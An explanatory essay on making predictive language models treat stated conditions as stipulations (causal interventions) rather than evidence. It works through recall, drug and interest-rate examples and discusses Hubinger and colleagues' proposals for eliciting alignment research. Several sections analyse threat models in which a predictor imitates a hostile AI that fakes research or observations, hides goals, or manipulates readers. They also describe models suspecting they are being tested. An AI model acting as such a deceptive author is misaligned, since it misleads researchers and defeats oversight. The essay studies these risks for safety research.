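# Getting Predictive Models to Treat Stated Conditions as Stipulations Rather Than Evidence

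## Stated conditions as evidence and as stipulations

A predictor is a model trained to give probabilities for text or statements, which people use for those probabilities rather than as an agent. Every large language model starts out as one. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model can take any stretch of text and give a probability for each possible continuation.

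People often include a stated condition when they question a predictive model, as in "Suppose a company recalls one of its products. How likely are reports of injuries?" The model will normally treat the recall as evidence. Companies seldom recall products that work, so the recall makes a dangerous defect more likely, which in turn makes injuries more likely. On this evidential reading, the condition is an observation that changes the probability of whatever might have caused it. The person asking may instead have wanted the model to take the recall as given and leave the rest of the world as it was. A condition meant in that way is a stipulation. The difference between "if they recalled it" and "if they were to recall it" is a weak hint about which reading the asker intends.

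### Prompts as observations

To condition on x is to keep only the cases in which x holds and see how often y holds among them:

P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x)

The operation ignores what causes what. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a two-page note on causal reasoning, gives the example of a customer who buys toothpaste. Seeing the purchase raises the probability that the customer also buys floss, and sales data alone are enough to calculate by how much.

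*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to prompts. It adapts an example from an earlier report by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who imagined a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process that turns the world into training data. Things happen, people write about them on the internet, and developers scrape, filter and tokenize the result. Hidden states are features of the world that the predictor never sees directly but that explain what it does see. Given a prompt, the predictor infers which hidden states would most likely have produced that text, a step the paper calls back inference. It then predicts the continuation from those states.

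A predictor can use a statement about the future to infer facts about the present. If someone is going to dig up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure is very probably there today. The inference also depends heavily on the predictor's other information. Given that Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he moved home to family, while a model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there was an earthquake.

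A user of such a predictor can never condition on a fact directly, only on what the cameras would show. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional. In an example from the report by Christiano and colleagues, a thief takes a diamond from a vault and puts a screen in front of the camera so that the picture stays the same. Text has a similar gap between fact and observation, since a document can contain the sentence "the company recalled the product" even if there was no recall. A document's date or web address narrows the gap, though people can fake or mislabel those too.

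When a reader of Hubinger and colleagues' forum version asked how literally to take this account, one of the authors replied that they did not expect a real model to contain a network of explicit hidden variables or to carry out literal back inference. Both were ways of thinking about how a predictor might work. Later evidence supports a more literal reading than that reply suggested. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long strings of the letters F, Q and V. Each string came from a hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states and emits a letter at each move. An ideal predictor of such a string keeps a running probability for each unseen state. A linear fit recovered those probabilities from the models' internal activations, and at its best layer it explained between 83 and 99 per cent of the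 variance, depending on the model and the process. Fits to shuffled or random probabilities failed. Targeted edits to that part of the activations left predictions about as good as before, whereas swapping in an unrelated set of probabilities made them much worse.

The strings are artificial and 20,000 tokens long, and the researchers selected 40 processes that the models could predict well. On half the processes in two of the four families, the smallest model did no better than a rule that uses only the previous letter. So the result does not show what a model infers from a sentence about a recall. It does give good reason to take the idea that models infer hidden states literally.

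### Seeing, setting and imagining

The notation for the alternative comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines it on a structural causal model, which consists of background variables, with a probability for each of their possible states, and rules that compute every other variable from its causes and the background variables. To observe that X = x, one keeps the rules, drops every background state that would have led to another value of X, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. To intervene, written do(X = x), one replaces the rule for X with the constant x and keeps the original probability of every background state. P(y | do(x)) is then the total probability of the background states that yield y under the altered rules.

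Their simplest illustration uses the sum and difference of two dice. Anyone who sees that the sum is 2 knows that both dice show one, so the difference is zero. Now suppose somebody announces a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. The announcement doesn't affect the dice, so the probability of a zero difference stays at 1/6.

In a medical example from the same chapter, the two operations even give effects in opposite directions. Patients who take a certain drug survive with probability 0.74, and patients who do not take it survive with probability 0.32. But survival would be 0.25 if everyone were given the drug and 0.40 if no one were. This happens because doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with hypertension, and in this invented population only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop hypertension. Taking the drug is therefore good evidence of resistance, even though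 the drug harms anyone who lacks it.

A more everyday version appears on the forum LessWrong, in a reply to jbco, who had asked what the do-operator does. The person replying cooks dinner every evening from whatever is in the house, and makes instant ramen when there is little to choose from. If we observe that dinner is ramen, we can infer that the cupboard was probably bare beforehand and will look bare afterwards. If something outside forces the cook to make ramen, we still know what is for dinner, but we learn nothing about the cupboard, before or after. Someone who confused the two cases would conclude that forcing a cook to make ramen empties the cupboard. Conditioning changes beliefs about both causes and effects, while intervening changes only beliefs about effects.

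A third kind of query, the counterfactual, concerns what would have happened in a particular case had X been different. Answering it takes three steps, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) names abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the background from what is known about the actual case, action sets the condition as in an intervention, and prediction works out the outcome with the inferred background in place. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that omitting the action step gives ordinary conditioning, and omitting the abduction step gives an ordinary intervention. In the drug example, only about 2 per cent of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived had they received the drug, compared with 25 per cent of the population at large, because their deaths show that nearly all of them lacked resistance.

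Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of P(y | x) does not determine P(y | do(x)), and complete knowledge of interventions does not determine the counterfactuals. Answering an interventional question from observational data, or a counterfactual question from interventional data, therefore generally requires further information about the causal structure.

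### The recall in numbers

Suppose a product has a serious fault with probability 0.10. The company recalls the product with probability 0.9 if it has the fault and, out of caution or by mistake, with probability 0.05 if it doesn't. Injury reports appear with probability 0.5 if the product has the fault and 0.02 if it doesn't, and the recall has no effect on them. The fault is a confounder, a hidden cause of both the condition (the recall) and the outcome (the injury reports).

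On the evidential reading, a recall can occur with a fault (0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09) or without one (0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045), so its overall probability is 0.135. The probability of a fault given a recall is 0.09 / 0.135, or 0.67. The probability of reports given a recall is therefore 0.67 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.02 = 0.34.

If a regulator instead chooses products at random and orders their recall, the recall carries no information about the product, so the probability of a fault remains 0.10. The probability of reports is then 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.068, which is the same as before the recall was mentioned and one-fifth of the evidential answer.

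For the counterfactual, suppose we know that no recall took place and ask how likely reports would have been had there been one. The absence of a recall is evidence against a fault, and lowers its probability to 0.01 / 0.865, about 0.012. Setting the recall does not change that probability, and the probability of reports is then 0.026.

Which of these numbers is correct depends on the question. The answer is 0.34 for someone who has just read about a recall in the newspaper, and 0.068 for an official who wants to know how recalls ordered at random would affect the number of injury reports. The gap closes if the question states the hidden cause. A predictor told that the product has a serious fault should give 0.5 whether the recall was observed or imposed.

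### Accepting a condition and intervening on it

"Take it as given" can mean two things. A predictor accepts a condition when it treats it as true, without doubting it or classing it as fiction, and still infers its likely causes. It intervenes on a condition when it treats it as set from outside, which leaves its beliefs about the causes unchanged. A predictor that fully accepts the recall gives 0.34. A training method could therefore make a model accept every condition and still be of no use to someone who needed the answer under intervention, 0.068.

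The philosophy of counterfactuals has a similar split. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) explains that interventional counterfactuals hold the background conditions fixed and change the causal laws so that the antecedent comes true. Backtracking counterfactuals keep the laws and change the background conditions. For example, if there had been a recall, something would have been wrong with the product. Acceptance is closer to backtracking, since the recall still comes about through its usual causes. It would therefore be a mistake to treat acceptance as a partial intervention.

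The two are easy to confuse in practice, and intervention can also be confused with disbelief. If the predictor takes the sentence about the recall as fiction with no bearing on the real product, it will leave the probability of a fault at 0.10 and that of reports at 0.068, the same values an intervention gives. To tell disbelief from intervention, one has to ask about an effect of the recall. Suppose that shops take the product off their shelves with probability 0.95 after a recall and 0.01 otherwise.

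| How the predictor takes the recall | Serious fault | Injury reports | Off the shelves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregards it as fiction | 0.10 | 0.068 | 0.14 |
| Accepts it | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Intervenes on it | 0.10 | 0.068 | 0.95 |
| Sets it counterfactually, knowing there was none | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.95 |

Only the last column distinguishes the predictor that intervenes from the one that ignores the sentence. Intermediate cases are harder to identify. A predictor that gives the sentence a 60 per cent chance of being a true report, and otherwise disregards it, will put the probability of injury reports at 0.23. An experimenter who looked only at that figure could mistake it for partial success at intervening.

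### When the condition is evidence about the text

Accepting and intervening both assume that the predictor connects the sentence with the event it describes. But a sentence in a prompt is first of all evidence about what sort of text the document is, who wrote it and why. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025), in *A Tale of Two Structures*, give a toy example in which 75 per cent of all conversations are about the weather and the rest are fairy tales, but texts that open with "It is a sunny day" are evenly split between the two. A model that treats this opening as an observation will continue with weather half the time. If the user has imposed the opening from outside, it is not evidence about the topic, and the model should continue with weather 75 per cent of the time. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner suggest that prompting is really an intervention of this kind, while training teaches the model the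 conditional distribution. However, the user in their example sets the wording, and setting the words "the company recalled the product" is different from setting the recall itself.

The most familiar way for a condition to fail is for the predictor to take it as a sign of fiction. Hubinger and colleagues imagine prompting a predictor with the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" to get a textbook on how to make AI systems do what people intend. The same title would suit an April Fools' post, and a good predictor has to allow for that. Similarly, a predictor might infer from small violations of the laws of physics in a video that it is an animated film. The less likely the condition is as a report of real events, the more likely other explanations of the text become. The explanation that worries Hubinger and colleagues most is that a hostile AI wrote it.

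The paper's observations of this are now dated, since they concern GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that unfortunately no single solution existed. When "ARC Technical Report" was added before the heading, naming an alignment research organisation, it wrote a report announcing a full solution. It was unclear whether this was the model's best attempt or just its prediction of what a document making such a claim would say. An earlier version of the model often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they had dates after 2022, but it was inconsistent and might reject an article with the date 2050 and accept the same article with the date 2100. The paper's conclusion, held only "weakly", was that GPT-3.5 took text about the future for fiction.

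A much stronger model later behaved in a very similar way. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* recounts how, in November 2025, a writer using Google's Gemini 3 Pro to edit a nonfiction newsletter about AI found that the model's reasoning treated the text as a "purely fictional scenario". The newsletter's date was in what the model took to be the future. The behaviour persisted in February 2026, when *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) collected further cases. When asked who leads the US Department of War, the model searched the web, found accurate news from 2026 and reasoned that it "screams alternate reality or satire". In other cases it supposed that the search results were simulated and that somebody was testing it. These are anecdotes from two users, and the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the damage was mostly wasted effort. They are still striking as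 evidence of how a model reads stated conditions, because every one of the conditions was true. The inference is understandable, since nearly everything with a late-2025 date in a training set that ends before then is speculation or invention, and a predictor that has learned this pattern will apply it.

In another family of readings, the predictor takes the text to be a prompt, perhaps one written as a test. Hubinger and colleagues described the mechanism. Suppose a predictor gives an event one chance in a million of happening and being reported in the news, and gives one chance in ten thousand that somebody would write the same report to see how a model responds. When it reads the report, it should favour the second explanation by a hundred to one. It might then predict how a person would continue writing the prompt, which is useless to someone who wanted an answer.

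One response is to make prompts indistinguishable from real observations, for instance by using a second model to filter out any that look artificial. The authors doubt that this can work, because some things are far easier to check than to produce. For example, a prompt supposedly from a world where someone has factored a certain enormous number must include either the correct factors, which nobody can supply, or wrong ones, which a single multiplication exposes. They prefer to let the model detect that it has been given a prompt and hope that training leads it to the intended generalization, in which a model asked to predict X predicts what its cameras would most likely show given X. It could instead learn to predict how the prompt itself would continue. Which one it learns depends on the inductive biases of training, which make some solutions easier to reach than others. The authors were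 quite uncertain about these biases, but they found the intended generalization at least quite plausible and expected AI companies to solve the problem for commercial reasons. Chat assistants answer questions instead of extending them, which suggests that the companies largely have. Real prompts in the training data can still cause trouble, since even a model with the intended generalization may predict that a given text most likely comes from a database of prompts.

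The intended generalization is also limited, because a model that predicts what its cameras would show given X is answering an observational question. For the recall, its answer is 0.34. A predictor that stops treating conditions as prompts therefore reaches acceptance at best.

A predictor may also take the text for its own output. This is often correct, because language models produce long passages by feeding each token they generate back in as input. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a model that notices this. Anything such a model writes next correctly predicts its own output, so accuracy no longer constrains what it writes. The GPT-3.5 samples, which are equally dated, faintly suggest this kind of noticing. The model gave the author's name as "an AI writer" when the prompt requested it at the end of an article the model had written on the future of AI, but as "Sophia" when the prompt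 requested it at the top, before the article was written.

A model that fails to notice which text it wrote itself makes errors that *Shaking the foundations* (2021) works out formally and calls delusions. Let x1 and x3 be text from outside and x2 text the model wrote in between. The right prediction for what follows is P(x4 | x1, do(x2), x3), but a model that treats its own words like any other text computes P(x4 | x1, x2, x3) instead. Suppose a model writing a news story happens to produce a sentence saying that the company has recalled the product, an event to which it had given a probability of 0.135. If it then treats the sentence as an observation, it raises the probability of a serious fault to 0.67 on no evidence except its own guess, and fills the rest of the story with injuries. Delusions are small when the outside text already says a good deal about the hidden state. If the prompt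 included an engineer's report on the fault, for example, it would hardly matter who wrote the sentence about the recall. The errors can be very large when the prompt is vague or ambiguous.

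## What stipulating a condition would gain and lose

A predictor that misreads a condition about a product recall gives a bad forecast. AI safety researchers became interested in stipulations for a more ambitious use, which was getting research out of a powerful predictor. They hoped to do this by describing a situation in which people had done excellent work and asking for the text those people would have written. Part of the attraction was that a predictor favours likely outcomes over extreme ones. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives the example that a predictor asked for a lot of paperclips would describe someone buying them at a shop rather than an AI that devotes itself to making them.

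### The hostile author

Problems arise when the user asks for better work than people are likely to produce. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares requests for an exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 and in 2022. The most likely players of such a game were exceptional people in 1990, but almost certainly machines by 2022. People are also unlikely to find a full solution to the alignment problem within a year, so a predictor given such a solution has to account for other explanations. One is that a hostile and very capable AI wrote it to manipulate the reader. The predictor would then output its best prediction of what such an AI would write.

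Hubinger and colleagues consider this dangerous even if the predictor is no more capable than a person. Nobody should trust a human researcher who is trying to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. The danger also doesn't depend on the training data containing text by such an AI, because the model only has to represent the possibility that one exists.

A hostile AI's motive for faking research is less obvious, but *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* suggests one. An AI that had taken over its own world might expect people in other possible worlds, where it did not exist, to ask a predictor about a world like its own. By staging a thousand years of fake alignment research, it could, with little effort, get those people to copy its designs. This is very speculative, though the argument requires only that some hostile AIs behave this way and that the predictor allows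 for them. *The Case for Predictive Models*, a later post, reports that the ideas in Hubinger and colleagues' paper largely failed to gain traction, though one commenter discussing them still called a predictor's imitation of a deceptive AI a "huge and important problem".

### Why more observations do not help

Describing a world in which powerful AI is unlikely is only a partial remedy. Hubinger and colleagues consider prompts that report a natural disaster at the chip factories, a slump in AI research, or a nuclear war that leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. These conditions make it less likely that someone builds a hostile AI during the period in question, but they cannot rule out one that already exists. The user can supply only an observation conditional, and the argument assumes that a hostile superintelligence could fake any observation or make it true.

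*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* puts this in terms of odds. Suppose a condition would come about naturally with probability x, and a hostile AI that anticipated the query would bring it about with probability 1. Observing the condition then multiplies the odds of a hostile AI by 1/x. Since x cannot exceed 1, the probability that such an AI already exists never falls below the predictor's prior. If that prior is 1 per cent, a condition with a natural probability of 1 in 100 raises the probability to about 50 per cent, and one with a natural probability of 1 in 1,000 raises it to 91 per cent.

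The relevant probabilities are the predictor's, which may differ from the user's. A user who considers nuclear war fairly likely might choose it as a safe condition, but a model that predicts international politics better might assign it almost no probability and treat a report of it as a sign of manipulation.

How much of this risk is worth taking depends on the alternatives, and only people with poor ones should use very unlikely conditions. The same post advises against any condition less likely than the prior odds of a hostile AI multiplied by the odds that the user's best other plan would succeed. If the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the other plan has an even chance, the limit is about 1 in 100. If the other plan has one chance in ten, the limit falls to about 1 in 900.

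All of this assumes the worst case. If a hostile AI would produce the observation with probability s, the odds change by a factor of s/x and fall whenever s is smaller than x. *Conditioning Predictive Models* acknowledges in a footnote that the floor drops accordingly. The motive is conjectural, so s might be small. But x is also tiny when the request is for work far beyond what people normally do, so the worry remains even with considerable doubt about the AI's motives.

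### Counterfactual pasts

The floor would be lower if the query concerned a time when a hostile AI was less plausible. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Developers could train the model only on text up to a certain date and ask about the interval since then, which restricts both the data and the questions. Or they could train it on everything and ask about a past that went differently. The second approach would allow very long stretches of imagined research, and Hubinger and colleagues call it very promising if the model generalizes well.

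Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, sketched a query of this kind in 2022 in *Conditioning Generative Models*. His prompt describes a world that banned machine learning capabilities research in 2000, restricted chips with more than 10,000 transistors and spent 2 per cent of GDP on the alignment problem. In the year 4000 its researchers announce a solution and publish a textbook, and the predictor has to supply the textbook's contents. One commenter worried that the most likely world to fit such a strange description was one in which a deceptive AI had taken over and was staging events for whoever asked. Someone replied by asking why that would be more likely than people having happened to do something strange. This is a disagreement about the sizes of s and x, and neither side had figures.

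A more basic difficulty is that the model's training data show that none of this happened. Data up to 2022, for example, contain overwhelming evidence that there was no nuclear war in 2020. If a prompt reports one, the model may predict a counterfactual past, as the user intended. It may also treat the prompt as fiction, or as evidence that a superintelligence has manipulated the past. Training on real events may pull the model's predictions back towards them, so that only small changes to the past work. The model's existence is also evidence about history. If the model treats its existence as fixed, it may predict that every alternative past leads to its creation, including a past in which people banned the research that produced it.

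Conditioning gives no answer if the data rule out x, because P(y | x) is undefined when its denominator, P(x), is zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that any answer then satisfies the training objective, and treats this as a safety risk because a hidden goal in the model could determine the answer without reducing accuracy. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) specifies a predictor called Scientist AI and guarantees it a unique answer only if the condition has nonzero probability given the data. A real model might give the war of 2020 a tiny probability instead of zero. Its answer would then depend on comparisons between extremely unlikely explanations, which it learned very little about in training.

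Intervening avoids the division by P(x), because it replaces whatever produced peace in 2020 with the constant "war". The model should still use the records of peace to infer what the world was like before the change, but should not carry them over into the altered world, where the newspapers would have reported a war. Accurate prediction alone does not determine the answer to such a counterfactual. When nobody can verify the causal assumptions behind the answer, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends reporting uncertainty or bounds. That advice is reasonable when the model estimates the probability of injury reports, but harder to follow when it writes a textbook.

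Developers could also filter out all training data that contradicts the condition. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model might then learn to predict the filter, and *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* adds that losing that data would make the model less capable.

### One paper, three possible authors

Which condition the user stipulates matters a great deal. Suppose, as an invented example, that the author of a forthcoming paper is an ordinary researcher with probability 0.98, an unusually strong human group with probability 0.01 and a hostile AI with probability 0.01. The ordinary researcher would produce an excellent paper with probability 0.0001, the strong human group with probability 0.05 and the hostile AI with probability 0.5.

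If the predictor observes an excellent paper, it multiplies each prior by the matching chance of excellence, which gives 0.000098, 0.0005 and 0.005. The hostile AI accounts for 89 per cent of the total.

The user might therefore try to intervene on the paper's appearance by stipulating that it looks excellent. Because that excellence would be imposed from outside, it would carry no information about the author, and the probability that a hostile AI wrote the paper would stay at 1 per cent. But the probability that the strong group wrote it would also stay at 1 per cent. The user wanted the predictor to infer a competent author and write the rest of the paper accordingly, and the stipulation blocks that inference too. The predictor would continue the excellent opening as an ordinary researcher would.

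A better query stipulates one condition and observes the other:

P(author | do(no hostile AI), excellent paper)

Suppose an ordinary researcher would have written the paper if there were no hostile AI, so ordinary researchers now have a prior of 0.99. The weights are then 0.000099 for ordinary researchers and 0.0005 for the strong group, whose share is 83 per cent.

| Query | Ordinary researcher | Strong group | Hostile AI |
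|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Paper observed | 2% | 9% | 89% |
| Paper set | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| AI's absence set, paper observed in that world | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| Paper observed in the actual world, AI's absence then set | 91% | 9% | 0% |

The last row shows how easily such a query can go wrong. If the predictor takes the paper as a fact about the actual world, it first infers that a hostile AI probably wrote it, then estimates what would have happened without that AI. An ordinary researcher would usually have written something else, and the chance of any excellent paper is only 11 per cent. A query that mixes stipulated and observed conditions must therefore specify which world each observation comes from.

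The figures are also sensitive to the assumptions. If only one hostile AI in a hundred would fake research, the chance of a hostile AI producing the paper drops from 0.5 to 0.005, and the probability that one wrote the observed paper falls from 89 per cent to 8. The benefit of removing the AI also depends on the quality of the evidence. Suppose "excellent" means only that the paper looks excellent, and that ordinary researchers manage this with probability 0.01. The strong group's share is then just 5 per cent, even when the AI's absence is stipulated. Jermyn anticipates this problem with a character called Confused Alice, who believes she is the world's best alignment researcher and happens to do well on the tests. He suggests adding observations that are hard to produce by luck, such as correct proofs of 132 theorems. The numerical example also leaves out AI systems that are not hostile,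 which would now be an obvious explanation for an excellent paper.

### Facts in place of reports

Almost all of the improvement from 9 to 83 per cent comes from conditioning on the fact that no hostile AI exists, rather than from the do-operator. If the predictor merely accepted that fact, without intervening, the strong group's share would be 84 per cent. A report in the prompt that no hostile AI exists would be useless, because a hostile AI would make sure the report appeared. The AI's share would stay at 89 per cent if the report were equally certain to appear in a world without a hostile AI, and would rise if the report were less certain to appear there.

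To condition on the fact, the model needs a variable for whether a hostile AI exists, separate from its variables for what people write about it, and the user needs a way to refer to that variable. Bengio and colleagues' design provides for this with a separate syntax for facts. They acknowledge that it only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model's answers to reflect what it internally represents as true. A variable labeled "no hostile AI exists" might track whether anyone has noticed one, in which case setting it would give the user another report that could be faked.

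### Absence without a cause

Intervening does have an advantage when the absence of AI is surprising. In the paper's example, a hostile AI was improbable to begin with, so its absence needed no explanation. Suppose instead that a predictor assigns a high probability to powerful AI within twenty years. It gives a major war in that time a probability of 2 per cent, and puts the probability of there being no AI at the end at 90 per cent if there is a war and 5 per cent if there isn't. If it treats the absence of AI as evidence, it raises the probability of a war to 27 per cent, and may then predict what researchers would write in the aftermath. If the user sets the absence of AI by intervention, the probability of a war stays at 2 per cent.

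A forum discussion of the research plan gives an extreme example of this. If a model assigns a one-in-a-million chance to humanity avoiding an AI takeover, events about as unlikely, such as a huge asteroid strike, probably account for most of that chance. Very few of the worlds without a takeover would then contain researchers working undisturbed.

To achieve this gain, the model has to represent what causes what. It has to leave its estimate of the probability of war unchanged, since war is a cause of the absence of AI, while changing its predictions about what researchers in a world without AI would do. The user also has to stipulate the absence for the whole period, or the causes that the intervention left in place would soon produce an AI. The resulting world is strange, with working chip factories and well-funded laboratories that never succeed. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the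 model might predict that people in a world with such oddities would conclude they are in a simulation and act on that belief. Stipulating a ban on AI research would give the absence an ordinary explanation, without any inference about why people agreed to the ban, but it would not remove a hostile AI that already existed.

A proposal can achieve one of these gains without the other. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also suggests asking for predictions about a world in which nobody reads the predictor's output, so that the predictions cannot be self-fulfilling. Because people seldom ignore a powerful predictor, the model might infer from this condition that an AI had taken over. The proposal therefore has people commit in advance to let a quantum random number generator determine whether they read the output. The user then conditions on the number that means "ignore". A truly random number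 has no informative causes, so treating it as evidence gives the same predictions as intervening to set it. But the predictor still receives only a report of the number, and it may infer that a hostile AI hacked the generator.

Bengio and colleagues require their predictor to answer queries that combine observed conditions with one kind of intervention, which sets the prediction that the system publishes. In response to this intervention, the model may change its beliefs about the future but not about the past. Stipulating a published prediction is easier than stipulating a hostile AI or a war in 2020, because the prediction comes after all the training data and no record in the data contradicts it. Their paper sets out requirements but does not report a trained model that meets them.

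### Authors in our own world

The same forum discussion raises a more general objection to prompting for research from a safer world. The user wants what an author in that world would actually write, but every text in the training data was written in our world, and a story set in a safer world contains only what its author imagined. No ordinary prompt can therefore produce what the user wants, whatever it describes. A critic replied that models learn from fiction, historical writing and mistaken accounts, and that better prompts and larger models should let users specify the context they want.

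The objection is convincing when a model treats the condition as evidence, because a predictor that conditions perfectly on its data will attribute a document from a safer world to somebody in this one. But the objection does not show that a predictor could never calculate the effects of a change to its own model of the world, and the person who raised it suggested that editing a model's internals might make this possible. The reply about fiction is weaker, since a larger model could become better at imitating novelists instead. The objection also exposes a problem with training a model to accept stipulations, which is that ordinary training data contain no documents from the altered world to compare with the model's answer. A model that had learned only what people here imagine about such a world would score just as well on existing text as one that had worked out what its inhabitants would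 write.

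## What an intervention on a text means without a causal graph

Even if a predictor could work out how an altered world would behave, the user would still have to specify which alteration they mean. The notation do(X) is undefined without a causal structure, usually given as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A user who types "suppose X" doesn't provide a graph.

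### The same records, different answers

Bareinboim and colleagues use two models that produce identical data to illustrate the problem. Their variables are abstract, but a rumour can serve as an example. Suppose Anna tells Ben whether a shop is closing and Ben tells Clara. Each message has a one-in-ten chance of being reversed, and Anna is equally likely to start with yes or no. When Anna says yes, Clara says yes 82 per cent of the time, because either both messages arrive intact (0.81) or both are reversed (0.01). If somebody pays Anna to say yes, Clara still says yes 82 per cent of the time.

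If the rumour instead starts with Clara and reaches Anna through Ben, a record of what the three people say has exactly the same statistics as before, but paying Anna no longer affects Clara, who says yes half the time. The same is true if we reverse only the arrow between Anna and Ben, so that Ben starts the rumour and tells the other two.

The records rule out some stories. In them, Anna's answer carries no information about Clara's once we know Ben's, which would not be true if Anna and Clara had each made something up and Ben had combined the two. But three stories still fit the records, and they do not all imply the same effect of paying Anna.

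The rumour is one instance of the causal hierarchy theorem, by which observational data generally do not settle interventional questions. For every structural causal model, there is another that produces the same observational data but gives a different answer to some interventional question. At the next step, some models have interventional data that settle every counterfactual question, but a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them. In one of the chapter's examples, half of all patients recover whether or not they take a drug. Those data fit a world in which the drug does nothing equally as well as one in which giving it to everybody would raise the recovery rate to 75 per cent. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, since observational data combined with assumptions about the graph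 often give the answer.

A text corpus is observational data about documents, but many of those documents contain knowledge about the effects of interventions. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of a seller who wonders what would happen if the price doubled. Sales data alone cannot answer this, because customers would change their behaviour in response to the new price. A text corpus also contains reports from sellers who tried raising their prices, results of randomized trials, and textbooks that explain why demand falls. A predictor trained on the published results of a randomized drug trial can reproduce them by ordinary conditioning.

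So the theorem shows that more text of the wrong kind won't help a text predictor answer interventional questions, but it doesn't show that a text predictor can't answer them. Another million news stories about recalls and injuries would leave the effect of an imposed recall as uncertain as before. Where nobody has run the experiment, the corpus contains only people's explanations, which often conflict. Training a model only to predict text rewards it for anticipating that economists will disagree, but doesn't specifically reward it for working out which of them is right.

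### One sentence about interest rates

Consider the sentence "suppose the central bank had not raised rates in 2022", where the bank is the US Federal Reserve. The Fed raised its policy rate seven times that year, starting in March, from near zero to more than 4 per cent.

The variable the sentence sets could be the policy rate itself or the path of future rates that investors expected, which matters more for mortgages than any single decision. "Not raised" could also mean either holding the rate or cutting it.

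It is also unclear what causes the change. The bank's officials might have misjudged inflation or cared more about unemployment, or Congress might have forbidden them to act. Households that see the bank ignore inflation may expect prices to keep rising and demand higher wages, but they may not if they know that a law bars the bank from acting for a year.

The start date of the change also matters, because officials had signalled the rises well before March and lenders had already put up mortgage rates in anticipation. If the change begins at the March meeting, the signals stay in place and the altered world starts with the bank not making the rises its officials had signalled. If it begins the previous autumn, the signals can disappear. The sentence also leaves open whether the bank may start raising rates in January 2023.

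The user presumably wants to keep some facts, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the inflation figures published before the first rise. It is less clear whether to keep the inflation figures from late 2022, because they partly reflect the rises.

The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines treat the "how" question formally in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. They imagine researchers who want to know how total cholesterol affects heart disease, unaware that the total combines HDL, which protects the heart, and LDL, which harms it. A "medium" total can mean high HDL with low LDL, in which case the risk of heart disease is 0.1, or the reverse, in which case it is 0.8. Setting the total to medium therefore has no single effect, so the condition is ambiguous as a stipulation. It is still clear as evidence, because conditioning on it gives a single answer.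 With the frequencies in their example, 61 per cent of people with a medium total have heart disease, since most of them have the harmful combination.

Spirtes and Scheines consider four replies to someone who asks for the effect of changing cholesterol: giving the full range of values, putting prior probabilities on the ways of making the change, answering "can't tell", and giving one value without warning that there are others. They call the last reply misleading and point out that a randomized trial would produce it, because the trial has to change cholesterol in some particular way and its results would not show that the method mattered. A predictor that answers the interest-rate question with one number gives the same kind of misleading reply.

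Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the user asks next. In a second version of the example, both combinations give a heart disease risk of 0.3, so it makes no difference how the total came to be medium. But the same intervention has an ambiguous effect on another disease, whose risk is 0.2 with low HDL and 0.9 with high HDL. Likewise, savers' earnings on deposits in 2022 would depend very little on why the bank held rates, while wage demands might depend on it a great deal.

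*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) notes that causal claims also depend on whether the intervention is hard or soft. A hard intervention keeps the rate near zero whatever happens. A soft one changes how the bank responds to events, and might describe a more patient bank that did not raise the rate in 2022 but would have done so if inflation had reached 15 per cent.

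### Graph surgery

On a causal graph, Pearl's do(X) removes every arrow into X. An invented example shows what must be in place before we can do this. Suppose inflationary pressure is strong in half of all years like 2022 and weak in the other half. The central bank raises rates with probability 0.9 when the pressure is strong and 0.1 when it is weak. Under weak pressure, inflation persists with probability 0.1 whatever the bank does. Under strong pressure, it persists with probability 0.4 if the bank raises rates and 0.8 if it doesn't.

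In the records of such years, inflation persists after 37 per cent of rises but after only 17 per cent of decisions not to raise, because the bank mostly holds rates when it has little to worry about. Surgery cuts the arrow from pressure to the decision, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The sentence about 2022 is a counterfactual, though, and the user knows that the bank did raise rates. That makes strong pressure 90 per cent likely, and the answer becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. (This ignores what inflation went on to do, which would be further evidence.)

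The records of interest rates and inflation fit other causal graphs just as well. Perhaps inflationary pressure causes both, and rate rises have no effect on inflation. Or perhaps rate rises push prices up because firms pass on their borrowing costs, and nothing else connects rates and inflation.

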